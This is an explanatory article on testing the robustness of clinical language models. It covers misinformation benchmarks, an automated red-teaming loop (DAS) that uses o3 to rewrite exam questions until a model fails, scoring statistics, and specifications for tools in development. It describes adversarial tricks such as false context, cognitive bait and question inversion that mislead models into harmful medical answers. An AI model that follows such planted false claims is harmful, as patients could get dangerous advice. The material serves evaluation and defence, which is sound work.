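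Some of these failures are debatable because many hospital tools are supposed to follow the documents they receive, including local rules that differ from textbooks. A careful doctor would question a surprising rule before acting on it, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that. Some items were also flawed. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample and judged that the original answer remained correct in 84.3% of cases and that the added text was clinically plausible in 80.9%. Flaws on that scale are worth correcting for, but they can't explain the loss of half the right answers.

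The panel also read 89 of the models' replies and found that 34 (38.2%) were wrong, incorporated the false claim and could have caused serious harm. That share applies only to the sample, which seems to contain more errors than usual. At least 75 of the 89 replies (84%) were wrong, compared with 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning across the whole benchmark.

False context did less harm when Zhou and colleagues gave every option a supporting statement, true for the right option and false for the others. Average accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as on the original questions, although 18.7% of the right answers still became wrong. In the three models that received it, a warning that added context might be false reduced the share of right answers lost by 10 to 14 percentage points. On a set of especially hard questions, a search tool cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses from 81.5% to 16.1%,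 while Flash-Lite still lost 40.7%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a product that searches the literature will perform the same as the model alone, or that search will fix the problem.

The two studies' results differ widely, at about 7 points against 33. They tested different models and also used different kinds of statements. Zhao and Yang's claims were often off topic and came with a disclaimer, whereas those in MedMisBench were written to fit the question and favour one wrong answer. Robustness to misinformation therefore has no single value, and a tester who quotes a figure for it needs to describe the misinformation used.

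### Programs that search for failures

In all these studies, the tester chooses the change before seeing how the model responds. A program can instead keep trying changes until one makes the model fail, a kind of deliberate attack known as red-teaming. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) built such a program, called DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*.

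The main robustness test in DAS starts with MedQA questions and adds an instruction that more than one option can be correct. That instruction alone lowered the median score of 16 models from 86% to 80%. The researchers then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and let the program alter them with six tools.

| Tool | What it does | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the right option with "None of the options are correct" | The new option |
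| Question inversion | Asks which treatments are not the best | Every option except the original answer |
| Choice expansion | Adds plausible wrong options, for a total of eight or nine | The original answer |
| Narrative distraction | Mentions a relative's diagnosis or a pet's illness | The original answer |
| Cognitive bait | Adds remarks in favour of a wrong answer, for example that most colleagues would choose it | The original answer |
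| Physiological impossibility | Changes a temperature of 38.5°C to 48°C and adds an option for impossible information | The added option |

An earlier account of the work, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025), describes the search loop in detail:

1. OpenAI's o3 model reads the question and the record of previous attempts, then picks one tool or a compatible combination.
2. It applies the tools to the original question, so that changes from earlier rounds do not accumulate, and checks that the new version still has a definite right answer.
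3. The model under test answers. If it is wrong, the search stops and the question counts as a failure.
4. If it is right, o3 tries something that has not already failed. It uses one or two tools in the first three rounds and may combine more in the last two.
5. A model that is still right after five rounds passes.

For example, a model might ignore a sentence about a neighbour's sick dog and spot the temperature of 48°C, but answer wrongly when the question asks which drugs are not the best choice. DAS records a failure, even though the model handled two of the three changes.

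The median failure rate was 94%. Commercial models failed on 86.7% of the questions on average and open models on 98%. o4-mini had the lowest failure rate, at 69%. The models ranged from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the newest was more than a year old when the study came out in July 2026.

Question inversion was the most effective tool, with an average failure rate of 60%. The effect of cognitive bait is unclear, because it is described as "highly effective" in the results of the 2025 paper and "notably ineffective" in the discussion.

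### The check by clinicians

Two board-certified physicians reviewed 100 questions from each of three tools. They judged 96% of the inverted questions valid, 97% of those with an impossible value and 86% of those with extra options. Pan and colleagues considered the other tools "effectively 100%" valid because those tools make simple changes.

That assumption is doubtful for answer negation, which is almost the same edit that Bedi and colleagues made. Their clinician accepted the new answer in only 68 of 100 questions. Physicians who checked narrative distraction on another dataset judged 97% of the changes valid.

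*Beyond Benchmarks* gives a platelet count of 3,000 × 10⁹ per litre as an example of an impossible value. That is about seven times the upper limit of normal, but doctors have seen counts that high in rare bone-marrow disorders, so a model that accepted the figure would not necessarily be wrong.

A search also tends to select unsound questions, because it stops at the first answer that differs from the expected one, and a model is more likely to give such an answer when the expected one is wrong. Suppose 14 of 100 expanded questions are unsound, and a model is marked wrong on 12 of them and on 26 of the 86 sound ones. Unsound questions then make up 12 of the 38 reported failures, or nearly a third. To learn how many reported failures are real, physicians would need to review the failures as well as a sample of all the changes.

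### Why 94% is not the failure rate patients would meet

The rate depends on how many attempts the program gets. If each changed question had a 43% chance of misleading a model, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in five attempts would be 1 − 0.57⁵, or 94%. More attempts also produce more random errors. A model that answers an unchanged question wrong 5% of the time has a 23% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. A fair baseline would therefore give the unchanged question the same number of attempts.

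The failure rate in use depends on how common each problem is. If the problems do not overlap, it is the sum, over all of them, of

(share of cases with the problem) × (share of those cases that the tool gets wrong).

If one note in 1,000 contains an impossible value and the tool misses half of these values, that problem causes one failure in 2,000 notes. DAS doesn't account for how often a problem occurs in practice. It gives the model up to five chances to fail each question and chooses changes that are likely to mislead it, even if they are rare. It also starts only from questions the model got right, so its failure rate excludes errors the model makes on the original questions.

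Pan and colleagues ran a second test that needed only one attempt per case. They used 192 cases from HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions with scoring criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's o3 picked a criterion that a reply had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and changed the question to try to make the next reply violate it. The six best models failed in 76% of cases on average.

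Allowing only a single attempt removes the effect of repeated tries. Physicians judged 92% to 97% of the changes valid, depending on the tool. But the program still aimed each change at a chosen criterion. Models may also have met some of those criteria by luck the first time, since free-text replies vary and even the best model scored only 42% on the original cases. A second reply to the unchanged question would have shown how often that happened.

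These tests involved no patients or clinics, although MCML's article on the study is subtitled "Why Medical AI Fails in the Real World". They show that a program can find a misleading version of most questions within a few attempts. This is useful to developers, because each real failure is a case to investigate that a fixed set of changes might have missed. It is less useful for choosing between models, because scores differ little when most models fail more than 90% of the time, and each model was tested on its own set of questions and changes.

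### The objection that these are exam tricks

An exam question that lists eight treatments and asks which seven are not the best does not resemble anything a patient would ask a doctor. *MedMisBench* and the study by Bedi and colleagues also rely on exam questions. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, warns that robustness tests can differ from clinical reality.

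Pan and colleagues rate some of their changes, such as data-entry errors and patients' false beliefs, as highly plausible, information overload as moderately plausible, and logical puzzles such as question inversion as implausible. They defend the puzzles as tests of whether a model understands the medicine. A model that can pick the best drug but can't say which drugs are not the best may have memorised the answer.

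The argument is partly convincing, but a model can fail for other reasons. To pass an inverted question, it must select every remaining option. A model that judged each of five options correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 59% of the time. Another weakness is that the researchers themselves rate the tool with the highest failure rate as implausible. A hospital would learn more from a separate overall result for the realistic changes than from the 94%.

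Some of the exam versions may be too easy, because they give the model a hint that a hospital tool wouldn't get when a nurse mistypes a number. When DAS inserts an impossible temperature, it also adds an answer option for impossible information and instructs the model to choose that option if it applies.

Many of the puzzles also have counterparts in ordinary care. When doctors ask which medicines a patient should stop taking before surgery, they are asking something close to an inverted question. A triage form may have no category that fits the patient, just as an altered exam question may have no right answer among its original options. A tester who suspects that a model relies on shortcuts can write such cases with a clinician and run them through the actual tool. If the tool recommends stopping the wrong medicine, the failure matters whether the cause is memorisation or a misread question.

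## How test results are scored

Suppose a clinic's triage tool sorts 400 patient messages into urgent and routine and gets 360 right. A tester adds typos to every message and submits them again, and 24 of the right answers become wrong and 8 of the wrong ones become right.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 336 | 24 | 360 |
| Wrong on the original | 8 | 32 | 40 |
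| Total | 344 | 56 | 400 |

The tool changed its answer on 32 messages, or 8%, but accuracy fell only from 90% to 86% because 8 corrections offset a third of the 24 new errors.

### Five basic measures

In the formulas below, n is the number of cases, b the number that go from right to wrong, and c the number that go from wrong to right.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | (b − c) / n | 16 / 400 = 4 points |
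| Flip rate | cases with a different answer / n | 32 / 400 = 8% |
| Right to wrong | b / n | 24 / 400 = 6% |
| Wrong to right | c / n | 8 / 400 = 2% |
| Worst-case accuracy | cases right in every version / n | 336 / 400 = 84% |

Some studies instead divide b by the number of originally right answers, which gives 24 / 360, or 6.7%. *MedMisBench* calculates the share of right answers lost in this way.

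When a question has only two possible answers, every flip changes whether the answer is right. With three or more, a tool can also swap one wrong answer for another. Zhao and Yang found that false health claims changed about 19.5% of the answers of both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano, yet Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points and GPT-4.1 Nano's by 8. They infer that Qwen more often moved between wrong answers. However, the 2-point gap is only 6 answers out of 300, so it may be due to chance. Counts of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes would have shown how often each model swapped one wrong answer for another.

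A flip rate also depends on how much the tester changed the text. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) therefore calculates a separate flip rate for each strength of change. For the triage tool, this could mean one rate for messages with a single typo and another for messages with ten.

Worst-case accuracy depends on the number of attempts, as do the failure rates found by search programs, and random errors alone can lower it. If 6 right answers became wrong when the original messages were resubmitted, worst-case accuracy over the two identical runs would be 354 / 400, or 88.5%.

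### Could chance explain the drop?

McNemar's test checks whether a drop in accuracy is larger than chance would produce. It uses only the 32 messages whose result changed. If typos had no effect on accuracy, each of these would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 8)² / 32 = 8

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points.

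The pairing matters because a test that treated the original and changed messages as 800 unrelated messages would give p ≈ 0.08, and the tester might wrongly conclude that typos did no harm.

*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi et al., 2026), a review of methods for evaluating diagnostic AI, advises using the formula only when at least ten results have changed. For fewer changes, it favors the mid-p test, which is based on the binomial distribution. If the clinic had tested 100 messages and found 6 new errors and 2 corrections, accuracy would again have fallen by 4 points, but the mid-p value would be 0.18.

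McNemar's test can't show that a tool is stable. If 16 answers flipped in each direction, the statistic would be zero even though 8% of patients received a different answer.

### Run-to-run variation

To find out how many flips the typos caused, the tester resubmits the 400 original messages unchanged. If 12 answers flip (3%), the typos account for roughly 5 of the 8 percentage points. The difference between 32 flips and 12 is unlikely to be chance. McNemar's test gives 20² / 44 = 9.1 (p ≈ 0.003) if no message flipped both times, and stronger evidence if some did.

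Run-to-run variation adds to the flip rate. It also makes a measured drop in accuracy less precise, but not larger on average. Two runs on the same text are interchangeable, so variation between them should produce about as many corrections as new errors.

Many language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the same ten notes for identifying details five times at temperature zero, and wrongly marked between 310 and 329 passages each time. Claude Opus 4.8 did not accept a temperature setting.

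One reason a model can give different answers to the same text is that servers process several requests together, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Moving from one text at a time to batches of 32 changed the model's preferred next token at 62 of 32,640 steps, while running each text alone twice changed none. In all 62 cases, the top two tokens were nearly tied, so a model's answer to a borderline triage message could change because the server was busy.

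Some testers reduce the noise by combining runs, as Gourabathina and colleagues did by taking the majority of three answers. That suits a product that votes in the same way, but a patient whose tool answers once is exposed to the full variation. Other testers repeat only the failures, which misses the passes that would fail on another run. When Cho and colleagues did this, 62% of the failed tests failed in more than half of ten runs. The other 38% failed in half or fewer, so a second tester could easily have missed many of them.

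Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, took more care to separate real effects from noise. They placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four general benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, to estimate how the chance of a right answer changed. For question i, call that change Δᵢ. They report two measures:

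- Instability is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction: (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that suffered most.

Both measures would be above zero even if the extra text did nothing, because random gains and losses cannot cancel out in the first, and the second selects the questions most hurt by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance effect by drawing simulated "before" and "after" groups from the runs without extra text, then subtracted it.

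On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. GPT-5.5 gained 0.3 points overall but lost 10.0 on its worst tenth. Both models answered without extended reasoning, and asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its loss on the worst tenth to 6.4 points. The models showed almost no correlation in which questions were affected, so a hospital cannot assume that cases that are fragile for one model will be fragile for another.

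For free-text answers, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes sampling many replies to both versions of the input, converting each reply to numbers that represent its meaning, and testing whether the two groups differ by more than ordinary variation. The test's accuracy depends on how well the numbers capture meaning, and they can miss a negation, just as similarity scores do.

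### Removing false alarms

A clinician now reads the 32 flipped messages and finds that in 6 the typos changed the meaning, for instance by turning "no chest pain" into "now chest pain". Five of the 6 had counted as new errors and one as a correction. Without those 6, 394 messages remain, with 19 new errors and 7 corrections. The flip rate is 6.6%, accuracy falls from 90.1% to 87.1%, and McNemar's statistic is 5.5 (p ≈ 0.02).

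Reviewing only the flips favours the tool, because garbled messages on which it kept its answer still count as passes. The clinician should also read a random sample of the unflipped messages, without seeing the tool's answers. If 3 of 92 sampled messages were garbled, about 12 of all 368 unflipped messages probably were. Removing those 12 as well would raise the flip rate only slightly, to 6.8%, but the correction would be larger for a method that often changes a message's meaning.

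### Weighting errors by harm

Accuracy counts a missed emergency and an unnecessary urgent visit as one error each. Suppose 97 of the 394 messages are urgent. The 19 new errors are 11 missed emergencies and 8 routine messages marked urgent. The 7 corrections are 2 emergencies and 5 routine messages. The last row of the table counts a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary urgent visit.

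| | Original | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 10 | 19 |
| Routine messages marked urgent | 29 | 32 |
| Total errors | 39 | 51 |
| Weighted harm | 129 | 222 |

Total errors rise by 31%, but weighted harm rises by 72% because missed emergencies nearly double. If the typos had instead added 3 missed emergencies and 9 unnecessary visits, accuracy would have fallen by the same amount, but weighted harm would have risen by 39 instead of 93.

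Fazilati and colleagues describe a standard formula for this kind of weighting, called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p / (1 − p)

TP is the number of emergencies caught, FP is the number of routine messages marked urgent, and p is the lowest risk at which a clinician would want the patient seen urgently. A weight of ten to one means p = 1/11. The formula then gives (87 − 2.9) / 394 for the original messages and (78 − 3.2) / 394 for the messages with typos. The loss is equivalent to catching 9.3 fewer emergencies.

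Clinicians have to choose the weight, preferably before they see the results, because no calculation can supply it. A tester can show whether the conclusion changes under other reasonable weights. Gourabathina and colleagues avoided the choice by plotting harm and overburden (unnecessary escalation) separately, whereas a single accuracy figure would have combined them. On the question of whether patients could manage at home, Qwen2.5-32B had a lower overburden rate than several other models but did substantially more harm under some rewrites.

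### How many cases are enough?

A tool can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 300 tests and a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so after 300 clean tests a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n clean tests is close to 3/n. Showing that a tool misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss, not counting routine messages.

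Detecting a small drop also takes many messages. If 8% of answers flip, a test needs about 390 messages for an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point drop in accuracy, and nearly 1,600 for a 2-point drop.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, but variants of one case are not. A tool will probably pass or fail all ten rewordings of a message about a rare drug, depending on whether it understands the message. If a tool passes 300 tests made up of ten variants of each of 30 messages, and the variants always succeed or fail together, the tester effectively has 30 tests and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%.

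In most suites, the results for variants of the same case are partly correlated, so they give less information than the same number of independent tests. A common way to approximate the equivalent number of independent tests is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per case and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With ten variants per case and ρ = 0.3, 300 tests give about as much information as 81 independent ones. Results for several messages from one patient are correlated too. To calculate a confidence interval that accounts for both, a tester can repeatedly resample whole patients, keeping all of each patient's messages and variants together.

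### Testing many perturbations

The more perturbations a tester tries, the more likely one is to look harmful by chance. If sixteen perturbations have no effect and the tester checks each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, assuming the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with sixteen tests a result needs a p-value below 0.0031. The original typo result (p ≈ 0.005) was significant on its own but would not be if typos were one of sixteen methods tested. The correction is good at preventing false findings, but it also causes real ones to be missed. For a medical tool, missing a real fault may be worse than investigating one that doesn't exist.

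The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/16, the second with 2 × 0.05/16, and so on. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, along with all smaller ones. About 5% of the findings will then be false on average, at most. The typo result would pass if another perturbation had an even smaller p-value. (Fazilati and colleagues' worked example of Bonferroni contains a slip: they conclude that no result passes a limit of 0.00091, although two of their p-values, 0.0001 and 0.0002, do.)

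A tester can also use the first round to find suspicious perturbations, then repeat them on new messages. The same caution applies to results for separate wards, age groups and languages, since each extra comparison is another chance for a false finding.

### Variance and worst scores in a study of eleven models

In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) argue that variance and worst-case failures reveal more about clinical reliability than averages do. All nine authors work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical language software. They tested eleven models on 690 invented scenarios, many with missing context, conflicting details or other complications. Each reply received a score from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the models.

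| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.050 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.070 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.091 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 has a high mean score even though it failed at least one scenario completely. A single such failure could harm a patient, which is a reason to look beyond averages. But the lowest score is a poor replacement for the mean. It would rank GPT-3.5 Turbo level with GPT-5 and above Claude Opus 4.1. The lowest score can depend on a single reply, so one unlucky run or grading mistake can determine it, and it tends to fall as the tester adds scenarios.

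The standard deviation is calculated across easy and hard scenarios together. It also partly reflects the mean, because the scores of a model with a mean near the maximum have little room to vary. A robustness test needs to compare each original scenario with its changed version, and the standard deviation does not do this.

A count of dangerous replies with a confidence interval would be more informative. Even a model with no complete failures in 690 scenarios could have a true failure rate of about 0.4%.

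The grading is another reason to doubt the results. GPT-5 gave the initial scores, including for its own replies. People then reviewed about 10% of the replies, including all the high-risk ones, and found that GPT-5 tended to score replies too highly when empathetic wording hid a missing safety step. Feier and colleagues also do not say who made X-BAI, the top scorer, which matters because the study comes from a vendor.

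### What could justify a pass mark?

Fazilati and colleagues suggest defining a robustness threshold as the most noise a model can take before its performance falls by more than an acceptable amount. Their example of an acceptable drop is less than 5% in F1. They give no reason for that number, and they propose it for noise added to one input feature at a time, such as a measurement, rather than for changes to text. Joshi and colleagues also used 5% as their limit for a stable result.

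A 5% limit can mean 5 points or 5% of the original score, and whether the tool passes also depends on the measure. After the false alarms are removed, the triage tool's accuracy falls by 3.0 points, which is within a 5-point limit, but its F1 for urgent messages falls by 6.3 points, from 0.817 to 0.754, which exceeds the limit on either reading. F1 is also a weak guide to harm. In the alternative case, with 3 extra missed emergencies and 9 extra unnecessary visits, F1 would still fall by 5.0 points, although the added harm would be less than half as large.

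The tool has not clearly met the accuracy limit either. The confidence interval for its 3.0-point loss runs from 0.5 to 5.6 points, so the true loss could exceed the 5-point limit. The whole interval has to lie within the limit to show that a loss is acceptable. Otherwise, a small, imprecise test would be easier to pass than a large one.

A defensible limit is based on what would happen to patients. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages a week and a fifth are as misspelt as those in the test. At the rate in the example, the typos would cause between four and five more missed emergencies a week. That might be tolerable if a nurse reads every routine message within the hour, but unacceptable if nobody reads them until Monday. The clinic also needs to know how many emergencies its current system misses and how often clinicians misjudge the same misspelt messages.

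Separate limits for missed emergencies and unnecessary visits would reflect the difference in harm better than one limit on F1. Each limit also has to be measurable. A maximum flip rate of 2% is unworkable for a tool that flips 3% of its answers when the input stays the same, and a test with only 97 urgent messages can't confirm that a tool meets a limit of one missed emergency in 1,000. The clinic should set the limits before it runs the test, because a team that already knows the tool lost 3 points can easily find reasons to set the limit at 5.

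## Using the tests while a tool is being built and updated

A limit on missed emergencies covers only the variations the development team tested, so before choosing a model, the team can write a robustness specification, a list of the variations the tool must withstand in its intended use. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025), Xian, Baker and colleagues proposed such lists after examining more than 50 biomedical models, some for text and some for images.

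They found no robustness test for 31.4% of the models. The most common evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets, which 33.3% of the models had. Only 9.8% had results from an outside site, 5.9% from data that differed from the training data in some known way, and 3.9% from synthetic data. The percentages fit a sample of 51 models, so 3.9% would be two models.

Consistent scores across datasets are weak evidence of robustness because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. If all of them contain carefully edited text, a model can do well on every one and still fail on a misspelt drug name.

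### From hazards to a specification

The team starts by recording who will use the tool, for what purpose, and how a wrong answer could cause harm. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, suggests listing hazards under six headings: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Zhou applies them to an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. The assistant makes no diagnoses, but a wrong date for a trial visit could still lead to a breach of the trial's protocol. Any medical advice it gave would count as a failure, even if correct.

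Xian and colleagues want each specification to name both the likely problem with the input and the aspect of performance to protect. One of their examples is a chatbot that helps patients request over-the-counter medicines. Its specification has nine lines, seven of which appear below. The tests and passing answers illustrate how a team might use those lines.

| Line in the specification | Possible test | Passing answer |
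|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 turns of conversation | The patient mentions an aspirin allergy in the first message and asks for a painkiller in the twelfth | No aspirin or related drug |
| Partly missing patient information | A parent asks for children's ibuprofen without giving the child's age or weight | A request for the missing details, or a refusal |
| Drug combinations and dosage limits | An adult who has taken eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets today asks for a cold remedy containing paracetamol | No more paracetamol today |
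| Adverse interactions and patient history | Add "I take warfarin" to a request for ibuprofen | A warning about bleeding, and no ibuprofen |
| Limited prescription authority | The patient asks for a prescription-only antibiotic | A refusal |
| Paraphrases and typos | Change "ibuprofen" to "ibuprofin" | The same answer as before |
| Off-topic requests and non-existent drugs | The patient asks for a drug with an invented name | A question about which drug the patient means |

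The warfarin test is directional, and the misspelling test is an invariance test.

The published lines still need numbers. The line on typos, for instance, doesn't specify how many errors a message may contain or how often the answer may change. No line covers a patient who needs a doctor instead of a medicine, such as someone who asks for an antacid but describes chest pain spreading to the arm. A team that listed the hazards first would be more likely to notice this gap.

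### Expected conditions and mathematical limits

Xian and colleagues call tests drawn from expected conditions of use "priority-based". They contrast them with "threat-based" tests, in which a mathematical limit defines the permitted changes. For text, the limit is often an edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If d is that distance and k the limit, the tool f must satisfy:

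f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k

This requirement is precise, and for some models it can support a mathematical guarantee. Testers can rarely check it case by case, because a note of 1,000 letters has 25,000 versions with one letter replaced and about 312 million with two. They usually search for the most damaging versions instead.

Edit distance also ignores meaning. Turning "hypertension" into "hypotension" takes two edits, while turning "shortness of breath" into "SOB" takes at least 16. With a limit of two edits, the tool would have to treat high and low blood pressure alike, and the test would never include an abbreviation that clinicians write every day.

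A priority-based test of the same tool would include the abbreviation and leave out the change of diagnosis. The two approaches overlap, since an ordinary typo belongs in both. A distance limit makes more sense when someone may be trying to defeat the tool, because an attacker won't keep to the errors the team expects. For ordinary clinical use, the priority-based approach is the better starting point, but its coverage depends on how well the team knows the tool's users.

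### Comparing candidates

The team next runs the tests on several models and prompts. According to Xian and colleagues, changing a prompt takes fewer resources than changing a model's weights or architecture, so it makes sense to compare prompts before considering retraining.

*Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) uses 500 scenarios to compare three ways of building a clinical model. It also tests them on changed versions of the scenarios, with reordered sections, missing facts and ambiguous abbreviations. On these, the safety score fell by 6.6 points for the paper's own method, 6.9 for an alternative training method and 9.4 for a model that retrieves documents. The 0.3-point gap between the first two amounts to one or two scenarios, which is too small to decide between them. The finding that abbreviations did the most damage to all three is more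 useful, because the team can work on that problem whichever candidate it picks. Some of the loss may have been unavoidable, since the test also hid 30% of the laboratory results, other illnesses and other drugs.

### A colonoscopy tool at two hospital trusts

*Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions*, published in October 2026, describes this kind of testing on a tool built for British hospitals. After doctors remove polyps from the bowel, the date of the next colonoscopy depends on the polyps' number, size and type. These details are split between a colonoscopy report and a laboratory report. The tool extracts them using four prompts in sequence to Microsoft's Phi-4, an open model small enough to run on a hospital's own server. A conventional program then applies the UK guideline.

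The developers compared five open models with identical prompts and settings. They developed the prompts on ten reports, which they excluded from the test. On 100 procedures at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, 96% of the tool's recommendations were correct (95% confidence interval 90% to 98%). On 100 procedures from Sandwell and West Birmingham, 93% were correct (86% to 97%).

For the noise test, the developers of the colonoscopy tool added between one and five errors to each London report, including swapped, missing and extra letters, split words and changes of case. They made sure the errors affected key terms such as "polyp", "adenoma" and "dysplasia". F1 scores "decreased only modestly". Scores for the number of specimens, specimen type and diagnosis remained stable, while those for polyp size were the most sensitive to errors.

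That weakness matters because the guideline treats an adenoma of 10 mm or more as advanced. If a deleted digit turned "12 mm" into "2 mm", the patient could miss a follow-up colonoscopy. The article's main text describes the effect on the extracted facts but not the number of changed recommendations, which a hospital would need. The tool also gave identical output in five runs with different random seeds, but this was expected because the seed has no effect at temperature zero.

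Overall accuracy does not show which patients the errors affected. The published precision and recall figures imply that three of the four wrong recommendations in London were for patients who needed an early check of the site where the polyp had been. Two of those three recommendations were for a three-year interval and one was for no follow-up.

The developers also compared the tool with actual bookings for 127 patients. A gastroenterologist read each full record and decided the correct interval. Thirty-two patients, such as those with inflammatory bowel disease, belonged on a different care pathway. Among the other 95, the tool matched the gastroenterologist's decision for 88 patients, while the bookings matched it for 75. The tool recommended too little follow-up for 3 patients, and the bookings provided too little for 13.

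Those are good results for the patients the tool was designed for. However, the tool reads only the two reports and produces a recommendation for everyone, including the quarter of patients who needed another pathway. Testing with typing errors would not expose that problem, but a specification could if it required the tool to refer patients with certain conditions to a clinician.

### What testing software automates

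Programs can generate changed texts, run a model on them and record the results. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) describes an open tool that combines four kinds of test: subgroups of existing data, automatic changes such as typos, adversarial attacks and separately written test sets. A team can save its tests as a numbered version, share them and produce a standard report for any model.

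Goel and colleagues tried the tool for three hours with a member of the Salesforce team behind a commercial sentiment-analysis product. The team was mainly concerned about bias, but the product performed no worse on texts containing any of nine identity-related words. Its performance dropped by up to 18% on some topics, by 6% with typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on an outside dataset. In all, the product did significantly worse on 12 of 172 subgroups, though with so many comparisons, several of the 12 could be due to chance. One of the tool's developers operated it throughout, so the session is weak evidence of how easily a newcomer could use it.

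Pacific AI's *LangTest* is a similar open library that includes clinical tests. Its makers claim that one line of code can generate and run more than 60 types of test, and that for some models it can also create new training data from the failures. They call it an "early stage" project.

Even when the tests run with one line of code, the team still has to make the important decisions. *Robustness Testing of Named Entity Recognition Models with LangTest*, a tutorial from John Snow Labs, applies 12 kinds of change to two models that extract drugs and doses. The company's own model did better than med7, a publicly available one, on most of them, but this is a vendor comparing its own product with a rival. The tutorial also sets the same minimum pass rate, 70%, for every test. A tool could therefore pass while failing on three in ten notes that spell out numbers as words, where a failure may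 mean the tool misses the dose.

KDnuggets' *Introducing the Testing Library for Natural Language Processing* (2023), an article promoting an earlier version of the library, acknowledges that "you will need to write your own tests". A general library does not include a hospital's local abbreviations or its list of hazards. Someone also has to check whether the changes it generates alter the clinical meaning.

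### Training on the failures

When a test fails, a developer who controls the model can add changed texts with their correct answers to the training data. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (2021) reports that several models retrained on a mixture of original and altered samples became more robust to that kind of alteration and also generalised better.

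A model trained on the tests may learn the tested changes and little else. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, measured this with BERT models and the CheckList suites for three general-language tasks. They trained on a mixture of ordinary examples and test cases, leaving out a different part of the suite each time. The score below is the harmonic mean of the pass rate on the suite and accuracy on ordinary text, so a poor result on either lowers it.

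| Task | No training on the suite | New cases of trained tests | Tests left out of training | Whole capabilities left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

All three models seem greatly improved on new cases of the tests they were trained on, but only the sentiment model beat its starting score on capabilities left out of training, such as negation. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried 24 combinations of training method and data, and the best raised the reading-comprehension score for left-out capabilities by only 0.5 points.

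Training on the suite without ordinary examples can severely reduce a model's accuracy. After learning the task from ordinary data, the reading-comprehension model gave exactly the right answer 84.6% of the time. After further training on test cases alone, that figure fell to 3.8%, although the model passed most of the tests. Mixing in ordinary examples prevented this drop.

*FHIRPath-QA* (2026) provides similar evidence from health records. Its models learned to turn questions about a patient into database queries. Training greatly improved their performance on new paraphrases of questions they had seen, but performance fell on types of record missing from the training data.

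Some gains do carry over to a related change. Ming and colleagues hid names of diseases, drugs and other topics in half of their training articles, replacing each with a label for its category. This reduced the share of correct labels lost when terms were swapped from 25.4% to 20.6%, and F1 on clean text did not drop. For randomised trials, the loss in F1 fell from 0.192 to 0.101. Hiding the names in every training article worked less well. Because the training and the test altered the same categories of words, these results are evidence of transfer only to a closely related change.

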